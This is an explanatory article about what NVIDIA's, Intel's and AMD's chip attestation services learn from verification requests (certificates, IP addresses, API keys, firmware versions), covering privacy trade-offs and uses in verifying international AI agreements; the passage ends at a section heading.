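# What chip attestation services learn about the chips and data centres they verify

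## What is chip attestation, and where does an online service come in?

In chip attestation, a processor issues a signed report on its own identity and the firmware it is running, and someone else checks that report. One of its main uses is in confidential computing, a group of hardware features that protect data while a rented machine is working on it. For example, a hospital that wants to run patient records through a cloud provider's AI chips cannot inspect those chips, but before releasing the records it can ask for a signed report, which shows whether the hardware is genuine and whether anyone has altered the firmware.

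NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, describes attestation as "independent confirmation" that a system is authentic and unmodified. The confirmation is independent of the operator, the organisation that runs the data centre, but not of NVIDIA. NVIDIA makes the chip, certifies its key, publishes the list of correct firmware and offers an online service that does the checking. That service needs to return little more than a pass or a fail, but every request gives it more information than that.

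### The roles

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Internet's technical standards, has a common vocabulary for attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published as RFC 9334, defines roles that fit any make of chip. It is informational, so it names the parties and the messages between them but leaves the formats to others.

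| Role | What it does | Who fills it for an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence, meaning signed claims about its own state | The chip, together with its host server |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with expected values and issues a result | The vendor's online service, or a program on someone's own machine |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | A cloud customer, a regulator or a treaty inspectorate |
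| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's signing key and other capabilities | The chip's maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the correct measurements | The chip's maker |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which covers its networking products, describes the company as both endorser and reference value provider. Where NVIDIA also runs the verifier, it holds three of the five roles. The operator has no role of its own in the scheme, although it controls the server that houses the chip and usually the network connection through which any evidence leaves the building.

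### One attestation, step by step

NVIDIA has published only part of how its version of attestation works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the rest for the H100 by intercepting calls inside NVIDIA's driver and attestation software. The H100 is a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), the most common type of AI chip.

At the factory, NVIDIA burns a secret key into fuses on each chip and issues a certificate for the key, which is unique to the chip and can't be changed later. When the chip boots, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which will sign reports. Each measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short digest that changes if the firmware changes at all. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which ties the reports to that chip.

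1. The relying party, or a verifier acting for it, sends the chip a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip puts the nonce together with its measurements and signs the whole with the attestation key. On the H100 the report has 64 measurement records and a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions.
3. The verifier checks the signature and then the certificate chain behind it. The H100's chain has five certificates, running from the attestation key's up to NVIDIA's root certificate, with each one vouching for the one below. The verifier uses its own stored copy of the root, since a compromised driver could supply a false one.
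4. The verifier asks an online NVIDIA service whether each certificate is still valid. This is the revocation check, and it uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).
5. The verifier reads the version numbers out of the report and fetches the matching reference values, in signed files that NVIDIA calls Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs). It compares every measurement with the values they allow.
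6. The verifier returns a result. One mismatch is enough for it to conclude that the chip is not in the expected state.

The order varies between implementations. The software that Gu and colleagues studied validates the certificate chain before it requests the report.

The nonce is there to stop replay. Without it, an operator could record one good report and present it for years. A chip that signs a new nonce must have produced the signature after the nonce went out, and a verifier can insist that the gap stay short:

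time of result − time nonce sent < threshold

Birkholz and colleagues point out that a nonce dates the signature only roughly and does not date the measurements at all, because the chip may have taken them at boot and stored them. Signed timestamps are an alternative, but they need a trustworthy clock inside the protected part of the device, which many devices lack. A relying party that wants a current answer therefore has to ask again with a new nonce.

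Steps 4 and 5 are the reason an online service is involved. Any machine with a stored root certificate can check a signature offline, but revocation status goes out of date. If a thief extracts a key from a chip, the certificate for that key still looks valid, and the verifier has to learn from the issuer that it has been revoked. Reference values change as well. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its RIM service, the company generates them as part of each build of its driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. The chip's maker is the natural source of both revocation status and reference values, and the easiest way to get them is from its servers.

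The verdict does not cover the whole driver. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that the check against the reference values still passed after they loaded a modified version of the driver's kernel module (the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system). According to the reply, the GPU signs for the firmware loaded onto it, including firmware that the driver delivers, but the attestation does not check the kernel driver itself. Checking the kernel driver depends on the separate attestation of the server's main processor, which often comes from another vendor. Intel describes a set-up with two verifiers, its own Trust Authority service and NVIDIA's service for the GPU, so checking one machine can involve two companies.

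### Whose address the service receives

RFC 9334 describes two ways to route the messages. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to relying parties, as a traveller shows one passport at many borders. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result, as an employer checks an applicant's references.

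The choice of model determines which machine connects to the service, and so whose network address the service receives. Under the passport model, the chip's host connects, so the service receives an address at the data centre, or the address of the gateway or proxy through which the data centre reaches the Internet. The request doesn't directly identify who will rely on the result. The host can also keep the result and present it to several relying parties, so a single request may cover many uses.

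Under the background-check model, the service receives the relying party's address. A bank that verifies its rented GPUs this way shows the vendor that the request came from the bank. An inspectorate that forwards evidence from forty sites would appear as a single address submitting evidence for many chips. In both cases, the evidence includes the certificates that identify the chips. An operator can hide its address from the service by having someone else submit the evidence, but the service still receives the device identifiers.

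Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann (2026) compare the privacy of the two models in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, an early draft submitted to the IETF. Their main concern is the relying party, which handles raw evidence under the background-check model and could log it. They recommend encrypting the evidence so that only the verifier can read it. This does not reduce what the verifier learns, and they write that this exposure can be "constrained, audited, and made explicit, but not generally removed". That holds for any verifier that must read detailed evidence to judge it, but an operator can choose who runs the verifier.

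### Where the checking happens

NVIDIA documents several ways to divide the work, and they differ a good deal in what leaves the customer's premises.

With remote verification, a program on the customer's machine collects the evidence and sends it to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, NRAS fetches the reference values, compares the evidence with them and returns a signed result. The guide to this option is titled *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*, but that ranking does not take disclosure into account. This arrangement gives NVIDIA the most information, because the evidence itself goes to the company.

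In local verification, the evidence stays with the customer, whose own software makes the comparison. In the standard form, which NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* sets out, that software still goes online to NVIDIA for collateral, the reference values and revocation status that it needs besides the evidence. A request for reference values identifies a product and a version. For example, the identifier NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, which is in NVIDIA's public catalogue and reproduced on an IETF wiki page, is the same for everyone who runs that driver release on that family of GPU. A revocation query has to contain the certificate's identifier, as NVIDIA's *API Documentation* for the OCSP service confirms. If the certificate belongs to a single chip, the query therefore reveals to NVIDIA which chip is being checked, even if the customer withholds the verdict. The address problem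 also remains, because in the set-up that Gu and colleagues describe, the verifier runs inside a protected virtual machine on the same server as the GPU, and its queries leave from the data centre.

Local verification can also run entirely from stored copies, without querying the vendor at the time of the check. The nearest documented case is Trust Outpost, an on-premises product that stores RIM and OCSP data. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for sites with strict data-sovereignty rules and for air-gapped systems, which have no outside connection, and makes access conditional on an agreement with the company. Stored copies can be out of date. If NVIDIA revokes a certificate after the cache was last refreshed, local checks will still treat the certificate as good until someone refreshes the cache again. Refreshing can also give the vendor information, and how much depends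 on whether the site requests all the data or only the data for its own chips' certificates.

Checking attestations on site can be fast. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) timed 100 attestations of an Intel processor together with an NVIDIA H200 GPU. With the verifier on the same host and Intel's collateral stored in advance, each attestation took 1.16 seconds on average. A full check would take a little longer, because the verifier skipped one Intel check that did not work on pre-production hardware and ignored GPU measurements it did not recognise. The result still suggests that an operator could attest at every boot, or every hour. If those checks go through an online service, the service accumulates requests at the same rate.

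### Metadata

A request to an attestation service produces a verdict on whether the chip passed. Simply by handling requests, the service also collects metadata, which is everything it learns besides the verdict: the time, the sender's address, the device identifier, the firmware and driver versions, and how often requests come. NVIDIA's privacy notice lists IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify a GPU among the data it collects.

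Ounsworth and colleagues warn that stable identifiers can sit in places that even the implementers have not noticed, such as certificate serial numbers and the public keys that a manufacturer installs. Encrypting the connection hides these values from outsiders but not from the service. Version numbers can reveal that a device is running weak firmware, and Birkholz and colleagues note that someone who knows this can aim attacks better. They add that an observer may sometimes infer what the evidence contained from the timing or effects of its processing.

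### Why agreements on AI would use it

Arms-control-style proposals for AI include attestation as a way to confirm how many chips a party has, where they are and what they run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list security features built into AI chips as one of six largely independent layers of verification. The other five are network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The researchers say the on-chip layer offers the greatest transparency into what chips are doing, but that it faces unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that one of the parties does not trust.

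Today's attestation reports would do only part of this work. For counting, a signed report shows that a particular genuine chip exists and answered a challenge. A chip in a hidden data centre that never answers produces no report, which is why Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared sites as a separate task. Location is harder because nothing in the sequence above includes the chip's position. A scheme to confirm it would have to add something, such as a measurement of how long the chip's signed reply takes to reach a server at a known place. The reports also cover the chip's firmware and configuration, but they do not show which model an operator is training. Baker and colleagues list the step from verified system software to verified workloads among the open research problems.

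Counting also makes it harder to keep devices anonymous. An inspectorate that counts chips needs each chip's device identifier, because otherwise an operator could present the same chip twice. The identifier is incidental to a customer who only wants to know that a rented GPU is genuine.

Baker and colleagues want verification to be confidential, by which they mainly mean that nobody should be able to steal models, data or code. A rival government might settle for much less, such as the number of chips at a site, the date they came online and the firmware they run. Each of these can appear in an attestation service's metadata even if no model or data leaves the building. How much treaty parties or customers reveal by relying on such a service depends on what the company running it learns from the requests it answers.

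## What does NVIDIA's verification service receive with each request?

A request to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) includes a certificate that belongs to one GPU. NVIDIA documents the contents of a request in some detail, but its privacy notice, which covers what happens to the data afterwards, is two sentences long.

### The request

Version 3 of the service's interface takes three fields, according to NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V3*: a nonce of 64 hexadecimal characters, the GPU's architecture (its chip generation, such as Hopper) and a list of evidence. Each item in the list pairs one GPU's evidence with a certificate. Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, says the certificate field holds the whole certificate chain. For version 4, released in April 2025, NVIDIA's change log *Releases* lists more detailed claims in the response but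 mentions no new fields in the request.

The evidence consists of the challenge sent to the chip and the chip's signed reply. NRAS expects both in base64, a text encoding of binary data that anyone can reverse. According to NVIDIA's documentation of its reference-value service, the measurements in the reply cover fixed hardware settings, the VBIOS, the state of the hardware at start-up and while running, and microcode that the driver loads. The measurements are hashes, so NVIDIA can't read a setting directly from them, but it can recognise any hash it has already computed.

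Gu and colleagues found that two of the five certificates in an H100's chain come from the GPU. The Device Identity Certificate, which goes with the fused key, stays the same when the operator updates the firmware, but an update should change the attestation key's certificate. The other three certificates come from the driver. Any customer can install the same driver, so those three can at most identify a group of chips, not a single chip.

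A request can also reveal which chips are in the same machine. Intel's client software gathers evidence from every supported GPU in a machine, and its service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request. Gu and colleagues tested a server with eight H100s, so a single request could include every GPU in a machine of that kind.

NVIDIA can infer from one optional request header that a customer is probably testing software that is not yet on general release. Since December 2024, customers have had to add this header if they want a pre-release driver to pass attestation.

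### Accounts and keys

Until 2025, customers could use NRAS without identifying themselves. NVIDIA then announced that from 15 August 2025 NRAS and its two supporting services would require an API key, a secret string that the customer sends with each request. To get one, a customer needs an account with NVIDIA GPU Cloud, the company's online platform. The announcement calls the key a requirement but also says that requests without one are subject to rate limits, which suggests that NVIDIA slows them down instead of refusing them. Consistent with this, Intel's guidance of June 2026 treats the key as optional, warns that requests without one may be throttled, and strongly recommends using one in production.

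An API key makes it harder for a customer to stay anonymous, because it identifies the customer's account even when the request's IP address belongs to a proxy or cloud provider. NVIDIA's privacy notice does not list accounts or keys among the data the company collects. But the service must process the key to decide how to treat the request, so NVIDIA can connect a chip's certificate with a customer account. NVIDIA has not documented whether it stores that connection.

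The table lists what NVIDIA receives when a customer sends a request directly to NRAS. The second column shows whether NVIDIA documents that it receives each item or whether this follows from how the service works.

| Item received | Basis | What it reveals by itself | Does it identify one chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Privacy notice | The network that the request came from, which may be a proxy's | No |
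| Time of the request | Inference: any online service can record it | When someone checked the chip | No |
| API key, if sent | Authentication announcement | The customer's account | No |
| Nonce | API reference | Nothing, if it is random | No |
| Architecture | API reference | The chip generation | No |
| Certificate chain | API reference and privacy notice | The model and the individual chip | Yes |
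| Driver and VBIOS versions | Contents of the evidence | How current the software is, and so which known flaws it may have | No |
| Measurements | Contents of the evidence | Whether the firmware and settings match an approved release | Not normally, because chips in the same state should match the same reference values |
| Length of the evidence list | API reference | How many GPUs the sender is checking together | No, but it groups chips that probably share a server |

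None of the documented fields contains the customer's model or data, the chip's location, or the chip's utilization. Separate monitoring products measure utilization.

### The returned token

NRAS returns a signed token with the overall result and a separate set of claims for each device, according to NVIDIA's guide to the format. NVIDIA can fill in these claims only from the evidence or its own records, so they also show what the service can read.

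Most of the claims in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* are true-or-false results of single checks, such as whether the nonce matched. Others describe the chip. They include the hardware model, the driver and VBIOS versions, whether secure boot and debugging are on, and a "Universal Entity Id", or ueid. In a sample token Intel has published for a server with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the two GPUs have different 48-digit ueids, but all their other claims are identical. The ueid therefore appears to be a device identifier, and any relying party that receives the token also receives the ueid.

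NVIDIA has changed which identifiers it returns. Version 1.0 of the claims also included the GPU's UUID, another identifier for the chip, and could list mismatched measurements beside the expected ones when a check failed. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 omit the UUID but keep the ueid. Relying parties now receive one fewer identifier, but NVIDIA still learns nearly as much because every request still includes the certificates.

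Version 3.0 adds an optional claim about the connections between a GPU and the server's NVSwitches, the chips that link GPUs to one another. NVIDIA describes these connections as "unique". If that means each has its own identifier, NVIDIA could work out which GPUs share a switch, and so how a machine is wired. The documentation is too brief to confirm that meaning.

### Requests that arrive through someone else

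Some customers reach NRAS through Intel Trust Authority, where they can submit evidence from the server's main processor and its GPUs together. Intel checks the processor's evidence, forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS, and includes NVIDIA's answer in its own token. NVIDIA presumably receives Intel's address instead of the customer's, but it still gets the GPU certificates. If the customer has supplied an NRAS key, Intel forwards that too, so NVIDIA can still recognise the account. Intel can also identify the chips from the GPU evidence it forwards.

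Customers can also run the intermediary themselves. Trustee is a program that checks a workload's attestation before releasing secrets such as decryption keys to it. NVIDIA tells customers to set Trustee up in an environment they trust, but in that configuration it sends GPU evidence to NRAS by default. Even a customer who runs Trustee on their own premises needs to change this default to keep the evidence from going to NVIDIA.

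### The privacy notice and the service terms

NVIDIA states in the privacy notice on its NRAS page that it will collect IP addresses and information about the customer's GPU, "including the device's unique identity and device certificates that uniquely identify your GPU". It says it uses this data to provide the attestation service and for "security, debugging, and troubleshooting". It promises to delete the data when it no longer needs it for these purposes.

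The notice sets no fixed retention period. Debugging records might lose their value within weeks, but a security record of which chips have produced suspicious evidence could remain useful for as long as those chips are in service. NVIDIA could keep such records for years and still comply with the notice. NVIDIA's promise to delete data also implies that it stores some of it for a time, although the notice does not specify whether it keeps whole requests, extracted certificates or ordinary server logs.

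In the notice, NVIDIA does not mention disclosure to governments or promise to refuse government requests, tell the customer about them, or limit what it hands over.

NVIDIA (2025) makes much the same commitments in its service-specific terms for a free research and development version of the attestation services. These terms cover NRAS, the reference-value service and revocation checks. They also lack a retention period and any clause on governments. The wording differs from the notice in one place, where NVIDIA states that it collects the "device unique identity key pair". A key pair includes the private key, and anyone who held that could forge the chip's signatures. However, Gu and colleagues describe the private key as accessible only to a security processor inside the GPU, so the phrase more likely refers to the public key, which the certificate already contains.

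The terms bar production use, so a commercial data centre needs a different agreement. They are also an exhibit to the broader NVIDIA Cloud Agreement. Neither the notice nor these terms include a clause on governments, so a customer can't rely on them for a commitment on that subject, though NVIDIA may have made one elsewhere.

### Reference-value requests

NVIDIA's RIM service distributes files of reference values. An IETF wiki page reproduces a complete request to this service from April 2025, for the file that covers a network card's firmware. The request consists of the file's name, the address of NVIDIA's server and two routine lines about the requesting software, none of which identifies a device.

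Two such requests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, show NVIDIA which versions a GPU is running, or at least which ones someone is checking for. The file names do not show whether a customer has one GPU or ten thousand. An API key would also identify the customer's account, but not the chip.

The reply in the IETF example includes headers from an Amazon Web Services (AWS) gateway, so Amazon's infrastructure handles at least part of the traffic. The reply also includes an identifier for that individual request. This would make the request easier to find in a log, but it does not prove that anyone keeps one.

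NVIDIA's page on the RIM service has the same privacy notice as its page on NRAS, including the sentence about certificates that identify a GPU. But NVIDIA's documentation shows no place for such a certificate in a request for reference values. NVIDIA probably wrote one notice for the whole group of services, in which case it overstates what the RIM service alone can collect.

### Revocation checks

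Revocation checks can disclose more, because each query identifies a certificate by its serial number and hashes of the issuer's name and key. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the service verifies the status of "device identity certificates".

The issuer's name in the response shows that the worked example in that documentation checks a certificate for GH100 reference values, not a chip's own certificate. The GH100 is the chip design used in the H100. A reference-value certificate is used to sign files for many customers, so checking it would not identify a particular GPU.

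Other documents show that verifiers check the chips' own certificates too. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes software that checks the certificate chains for both reference values and device identities. The verifier that Gu and colleagues studied begins its checks with the Device Identity Certificate. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists a specific error for a revoked certificate in the GPU's chain. These are good evidence that an ordinary check of an H100 includes a query about a certificate unique to that chip.

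An outsider who saw the serial number might not know which chip it referred to, but NVIDIA issued the certificate and could much more easily look it up. A similar privacy problem exists on the web, where AWS warns that revocation checks by a user's device can expose information to the company that answers them. Web certificates usually belong to a site, so the query can show which site someone is visiting.

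A verifier doesn't have to send these queries at every attestation. The response in NVIDIA's example is valid for 24 hours, and NVIDIA's client software can store a response for up to 24 hours. With storage switched on and responses valid for that long, a verifier that attests every hour would need about one query per certificate per day instead of 24. NVIDIA would still learn that someone had checked the chip that day, but not how many times.

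When a customer uses NRAS, the service itself requests the reference values and revocation status. NVIDIA's list of NRAS error codes confirms this, as it includes failures to download a reference file and to reach the revocation service. The supporting services therefore receive these requests from NRAS, which has already received the customer's address and the full evidence.

### Why "local" verification can still contact NVIDIA

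Intel Trust Authority offers a local NVIDIA verifier, which lets Intel's service compare the GPU's measurements with the reference values itself instead of forwarding the evidence to NRAS. "Local" seems to mean that the verifier runs in Intel's service rather than in the customer's data centre, so the customer still sends the GPU evidence to Intel.

Like the standard form of NVIDIA's own local verifier, this one still relies on NVIDIA for its collateral, as Intel states. It replaces only the call that submits the evidence. Intel presents the benefit as reliability, because an attestation depends less on whether NRAS is available at that moment. Intel does not present the option as a way to keep information from NVIDIA.

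After the change, NVIDIA no longer receives the signed report, its measurements or the verdict, so it would not learn directly that a chip had failed verification. However, the reference-value requests still reveal the versions, and the revocation checks can still reveal the chip. If both come from the same address within a few seconds, or use the same API key, NVIDIA could match them and conclude that a particular GPU was running a particular driver. This is an inference about what is possible, and nothing in NVIDIA's documentation shows that the company does it. The match would be less certain when one busy intermediary, such as Intel, sends requests for many customers.

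NVIDIA's local verifier has command-line options for reading reference values from files on disk. This removes the need to request them during the check but does not affect the revocation queries. A customer who doesn't want to disclose which chips it is checking therefore has to deal with revocation separately.

### What the enclave could prove

NVIDIA states that NRAS runs in a "secure, attested enclave in the cloud". An enclave is an isolated part of a server that protects a program and its data from the rest of the machine. NRAS can therefore be attested itself, which may make it possible to check what it does with the evidence.

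The troubleshooting guide refers to a "Nitro Attestation Document", which suggests the use of Nitro Enclaves, an AWS product. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, an enclave can request a signed document containing its measurements from the Nitro hypervisor, the software layer that separates programs on the server. An outside party can compare these measurements with the values it expects.

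In principle, this could support a promise not to log device identifiers. NVIDIA would have to publish the enclave's source code and a way to build exactly the same program from it. An engineer could then build the program, compare its measurements with those in the signed document, and read the code to see whether it sends identifiers out of the enclave. The engineer would still have to trust AWS, whose hypervisor signs the document. Without the source code, matching measurements would show only that the program had not changed since the last check.

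Customers would also need access to the document. In August 2024 NVIDIA deprecated an interface called "attestation-docs", which, judging by its name, may have supplied it. The change log lists no replacement. NVIDIA describes the enclave as protection against "threats and tampering" and does not say that it limits logging. According to the privacy notice on the same page, NVIDIA collects the chips' certificates, so the company is evidently not using the enclave to keep them from itself.

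A proof about the enclave would not cover the rest of the service. One NRAS error message reads "Error talking to enclave to Attest the evidence", which implies that a separate component receives the request and passes it to the enclave. That component could read and copy the evidence unless the sender had encrypted it for the enclave alone. AWS notes that a Nitro attestation document can include a public key, which a sender could use for this encryption. NVIDIA's documented request format for NRAS has no field for a key or for evidence encrypted in this way.

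Even that encryption would leave the connection visible. NRAS needs an address to send its answer to and the API key to decide whether to apply a rate limit. The machine that accepts the connection can also record the time and size of the request. Each GPU adds a signed report and a certificate chain to the request, so NVIDIA could estimate from the size alone how many GPUs a customer was checking.

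## How much do Intel's and AMD's services learn?

NVIDIA's service receives a certificate unique to one GPU with every request. Intel and AMD, which make the main processors in many AI servers, have used designs that give the manufacturer less information. Intel's first service checked every report, but Intel normally couldn't tell which chip had signed it. The service that replaced it and AMD's equivalent identify chips, but customers can check reports without contacting the manufacturer each time.

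### Group signatures

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program run in an enclave on an Intel processor. Until 2025, companies could send the processor's signed report, which Intel calls a quote, to the Intel Attestation Service (IAS) for checking. These quotes used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a signature scheme that proves a chip is genuine without revealing which chip it is.

The scheme, which Brickell and Li designed at Intel, has three roles (*Enhanced Privacy ID*, 2009). The issuer is the hardware manufacturer, which creates a group and publishes a single public key for it. The members are chips, each with its own private key. The verifier checks signatures against the group's public key, so a valid signature shows only that some member of the group produced it. According to Intel, a verifier that checks a hundred signatures can't tell whether they came from a hundred devices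 or from just one. Each SGX group contained millions of machines with the same type of processor and the same firmware versions, according to *OPERA* (Chen, Zhang and Lai, 2019).

In Brickell and Li's construction, each chip chooses a secret number f, and the issuer certifies it without learning what it is. When the chip signs, it also takes a number B, called the base, and computes a pseudonym K:

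K = B^f

The chip includes B and K in the signature, along with a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a certified f and used f to compute K. The proof reveals nothing else about f, and nobody can feasibly compute f from K.

The choice of B determines whether signatures are linkable. In the unlinkable mode, the chip picks a new random B for each signature, so K changes and a verifier can't match two signatures. In the linkable mode, the chip computes B from the verifier's name, so it always gives that verifier the same K. A verifier with a different name receives a different K, so the two can't match their records.

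Linkability limits the damage from a stolen key. Brickell and Li describe a server that should issue only one key to each device. If signatures are unlinkable, a thief with one chip's private key can pose as many devices and collect a key for each. For IAS, Intel described the linkable mode as "preferred to protect against compromise".

EPID's anonymity depends on Intel not having the chips' private keys. If a chip's private key f leaks, verifiers can compute B^f and reject any signature in which the result equals K. Anyone who holds f can run the same test to find that chip's signatures, even in the unlinkable mode. Brickell and Li therefore require that the issuer never know the private keys. But Intel's later explainer describes an issuer that generates the keys and then destroys its own copies, which chip owners would have to trust it to do. Chen and colleagues report that SGX chips obtained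 their keys through EPID's joining protocol, but that Intel kept encrypted backups. Whether the backups weakened the anonymity depends on who could decrypt them.

### What Intel still received

EPID prevented Intel from identifying the chip, but Intel could still identify the customer. Because the processor encrypted the signature so that only Intel could check it, every attestation had to go through IAS. In its interface documentation, Intel required a subscription key with each request and an identifier for the requesting company inside each quote. Companies also had to submit a form and get Intel's approval before using the service in production. Intel could therefore record which company sent each request and when, and count how many each company sent.

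Chen and colleagues point out that Intel also received the enclave's measurement, the identity of the developer who signed the enclave, and 64 bytes of data chosen by the application. The measurement is a hash of the program, so Intel could recognise any program it already had, and could see how often a company attested each of its programs. A GPU's report doesn't cover the customer's program, so in this respect IAS received more information about the customer's work than NRAS does.

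In the linkable mode, each chip had a recurring pseudonym, so Intel could also estimate how many chips a company's requests came from. The estimate would be rough, because a chip that changed groups after a firmware update would presumably get a new key and pseudonym. Intel could not use the pseudonyms to link different companies' requests, because the base included the company's identifier. In the unlinkable mode, Intel could count attestations but not chips.

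Intel could instead count machines when they requested their EPID keys. Each machine needed a key before it could attest, and to get one it sent Intel's provisioning service its firmware version and its Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), which is unique to the machine. Intel could therefore list every machine that had requested a key, but EPID kept Intel from matching that list to the quotes that arrived at IAS.

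### OPERA, an open alternative

Chen and colleagues designed OPERA to keep Intel from learning which companies were attesting which programs. They assumed that Intel would follow its protocols but might quietly collect information. They thought customers could reasonably trust Intel's processors but had less reason to trust an Internet-facing service, which outside attackers or rogue insiders could compromise. They also considered a single online service too slow for applications that attest often.

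OPERA puts two enclaves of its own between Intel and the customer:

1. An issuing enclave, which can run on any SGX server, creates a new EPID group. It proves to IAS that it is genuine and gets a signed report from Intel, which it uses to certify the group's public key for a short period, such as a day.
2. An attestation enclave runs on each machine that hosts customers' programs. The issuing enclave checks it through IAS and gives it a private key in the new group.
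3. When a customer's enclave needs to attest, the attestation enclave on the same machine signs its report. The customer checks the signature without contacting Intel.

Intel receives quotes from OPERA's own enclaves but not from customers' enclaves. Customers don't have to trust whoever runs OPERA, because the code is public and they can check through attestation that the enclaves are running it. This assumes that someone has read the code carefully and confirmed that it collects nothing, that SGX is secure, and that the machines' operators have no reason to collude with Intel.

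In a test on a laptop, producing and checking a quote took about 19 milliseconds with a prototype of OPERA and 204 with IAS. Nearly all of the IAS time was spent sending the quote to Intel and waiting for the answer.

OPERA still depends on Intel, because only Intel can put the original secrets into its processors. Each attestation enclave also has to check in with IAS periodically, for example every day. If each machine ran one attestation enclave, Intel could estimate how many machines were in the scheme by counting the daily check-ins, though it would learn nothing about the customers' programs. The version that Chen and colleagues built can't run today because IAS has closed, but they also outlined one based on Intel's newer system.

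### DCAP: one request per machine

Intel released that newer system, the Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), in 2018. According to Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018), large enterprises and service providers had consistently asked to build their own attestation services. In a guide for data centres, Intel adds that many networks can't reach Internet services while they are running, and that some customers don't want to leave trust decisions to an outside company. The guide also mentions customers whose requirements conflict with EPID's privacy. These could include operators who want to know exactly which machine is attesting.

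With DCAP, the operator contacts Intel when it deploys a machine, not each time the machine attests:

1. The operator runs a tool on the machine that collects the PPID in encrypted form.
2. A proxy server sends the encrypted PPID to Intel's Provisioning Certification Service, along with an API key that the operator gets by opening a free account.
3. Intel returns certificates for a key that the machine derives from a secret in the processor's fuses. The operator stores them in a local cache with the other collateral, including revocation lists and information on firmware versions.
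4. The machine generates an attestation key, and an Intel-supplied enclave signs it with the key that Intel has certified. From then on, a relying party can check the machine's quotes using the cached data.

The encryption hides the PPID from others but not from Intel, which needs it to return the right certificates. Intel can connect each machine with an account, a proxy's address and a date. By counting the PPIDs linked to each account, it can estimate how many machines that account has prepared for attestation. The total would leave out machines for which nobody requested a certificate, and might include some that the operator has since sold or scrapped. It would not directly include GPUs.

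Intel no longer learns when or how often a machine attests, which program it is running, or whether it passes. The operator still has to refresh the cache, but this reveals little about individual machines. Intel publishes revocation information as lists that an operator can download whole, whereas a query to NVIDIA's revocation service can identify a chip. Intel's guide mentions needing an API key only for requests that return a machine's certificates, which suggests that operators can download the lists without identifying their account.

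When Intel wrote the guide, operators had to build the cache themselves, but Intel has since added caching software to DCAP. The certificate service now also covers Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protect whole virtual machines.

Chen and colleagues identify two drawbacks. First, DCAP's certificates identify individual machines, so a relying party that checks quotes itself can recognise a machine that EPID would have kept anonymous. On a public cloud, an attacker could use this to find out whether their program is running on the same machine as a victim's. Second, if only the operator has the certificates and runs the verifier, customers have to trust the results it reports. A dishonest operator could run customers' programs on machines without SGX and still report that attestation had succeeded.

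### Why Intel closed IAS

Intel closed IAS on 2 April 2025, after restricting access to the developer version in September 2024. According to Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*, many products that used the service were no longer supported, and the company wanted to concentrate on newer products, which worked only with DCAP. Intel had earlier said that it dropped EPID from its newer Xeon Scalable server processors because data-centre customers had moved to the type of attestation DCAP uses, to gain more control and rely less on Intel's infrastructure.

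Closing IAS may not have reduced what Intel receives. Intel recommended two replacements, DCAP and Intel Trust Authority, and Trust Authority customers still send their evidence to Intel. SGX now supports only DCAP's type of attestation, according to Intel's *Attestation Services*, and checking it requires a certificate that identifies the machine. Customers who moved from IAS to Trust Authority therefore probably let Intel link each attestation to a particular machine, which EPID was designed to prevent.

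### AMD's key service

AMD's Key Distribution Service supplies certificates but does not check reports itself. It supports SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for encrypting the memory of virtual machines. A processor with SEV-SNP normally signs its reports with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which is unique to one chip running one combination of firmware versions. To check the signature, a verifier needs the matching certificate from AMD.

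A request for this certificate identifies the chip. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) specifies that the request's web address contains the product name, the chip's hardware ID and the security levels of its firmware. On AMD's processors from the Turin generation onwards, the hardware ID is a random number. It still identifies the chip, but outsiders can't use it to estimate production the way they might with consecutive serial numbers.

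The request fields in the specification don't include an account or API key. AMD receives an IP address, but it could belong to the operator, a customer or anyone else who knows the hardware ID, so it doesn't show who has the chip.

How much AMD learns about a chip's use depends on caching. The certificate is valid for seven years, so an operator could fetch it once and give copies to everyone who needs to check that chip. AMD would then receive one request for each chip and firmware version. If a verifier instead fetched the certificate at every attestation, AMD could record the time of each one. AMD learns little more from revocation checks, because it publishes one list for each product line and the request doesn't include a hardware ID.

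A firmware update requires a new certificate, so a request for one could reveal when an operator updates a chip. To make updates smoother, AMD lets customers fetch certificates for firmware that it has not yet released, so a request doesn't prove that the chip is running the version the certificate covers. It's unclear how far ahead customers can fetch certificates, because the specification also lists an error for security levels above the latest one.

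### The key for cloud providers

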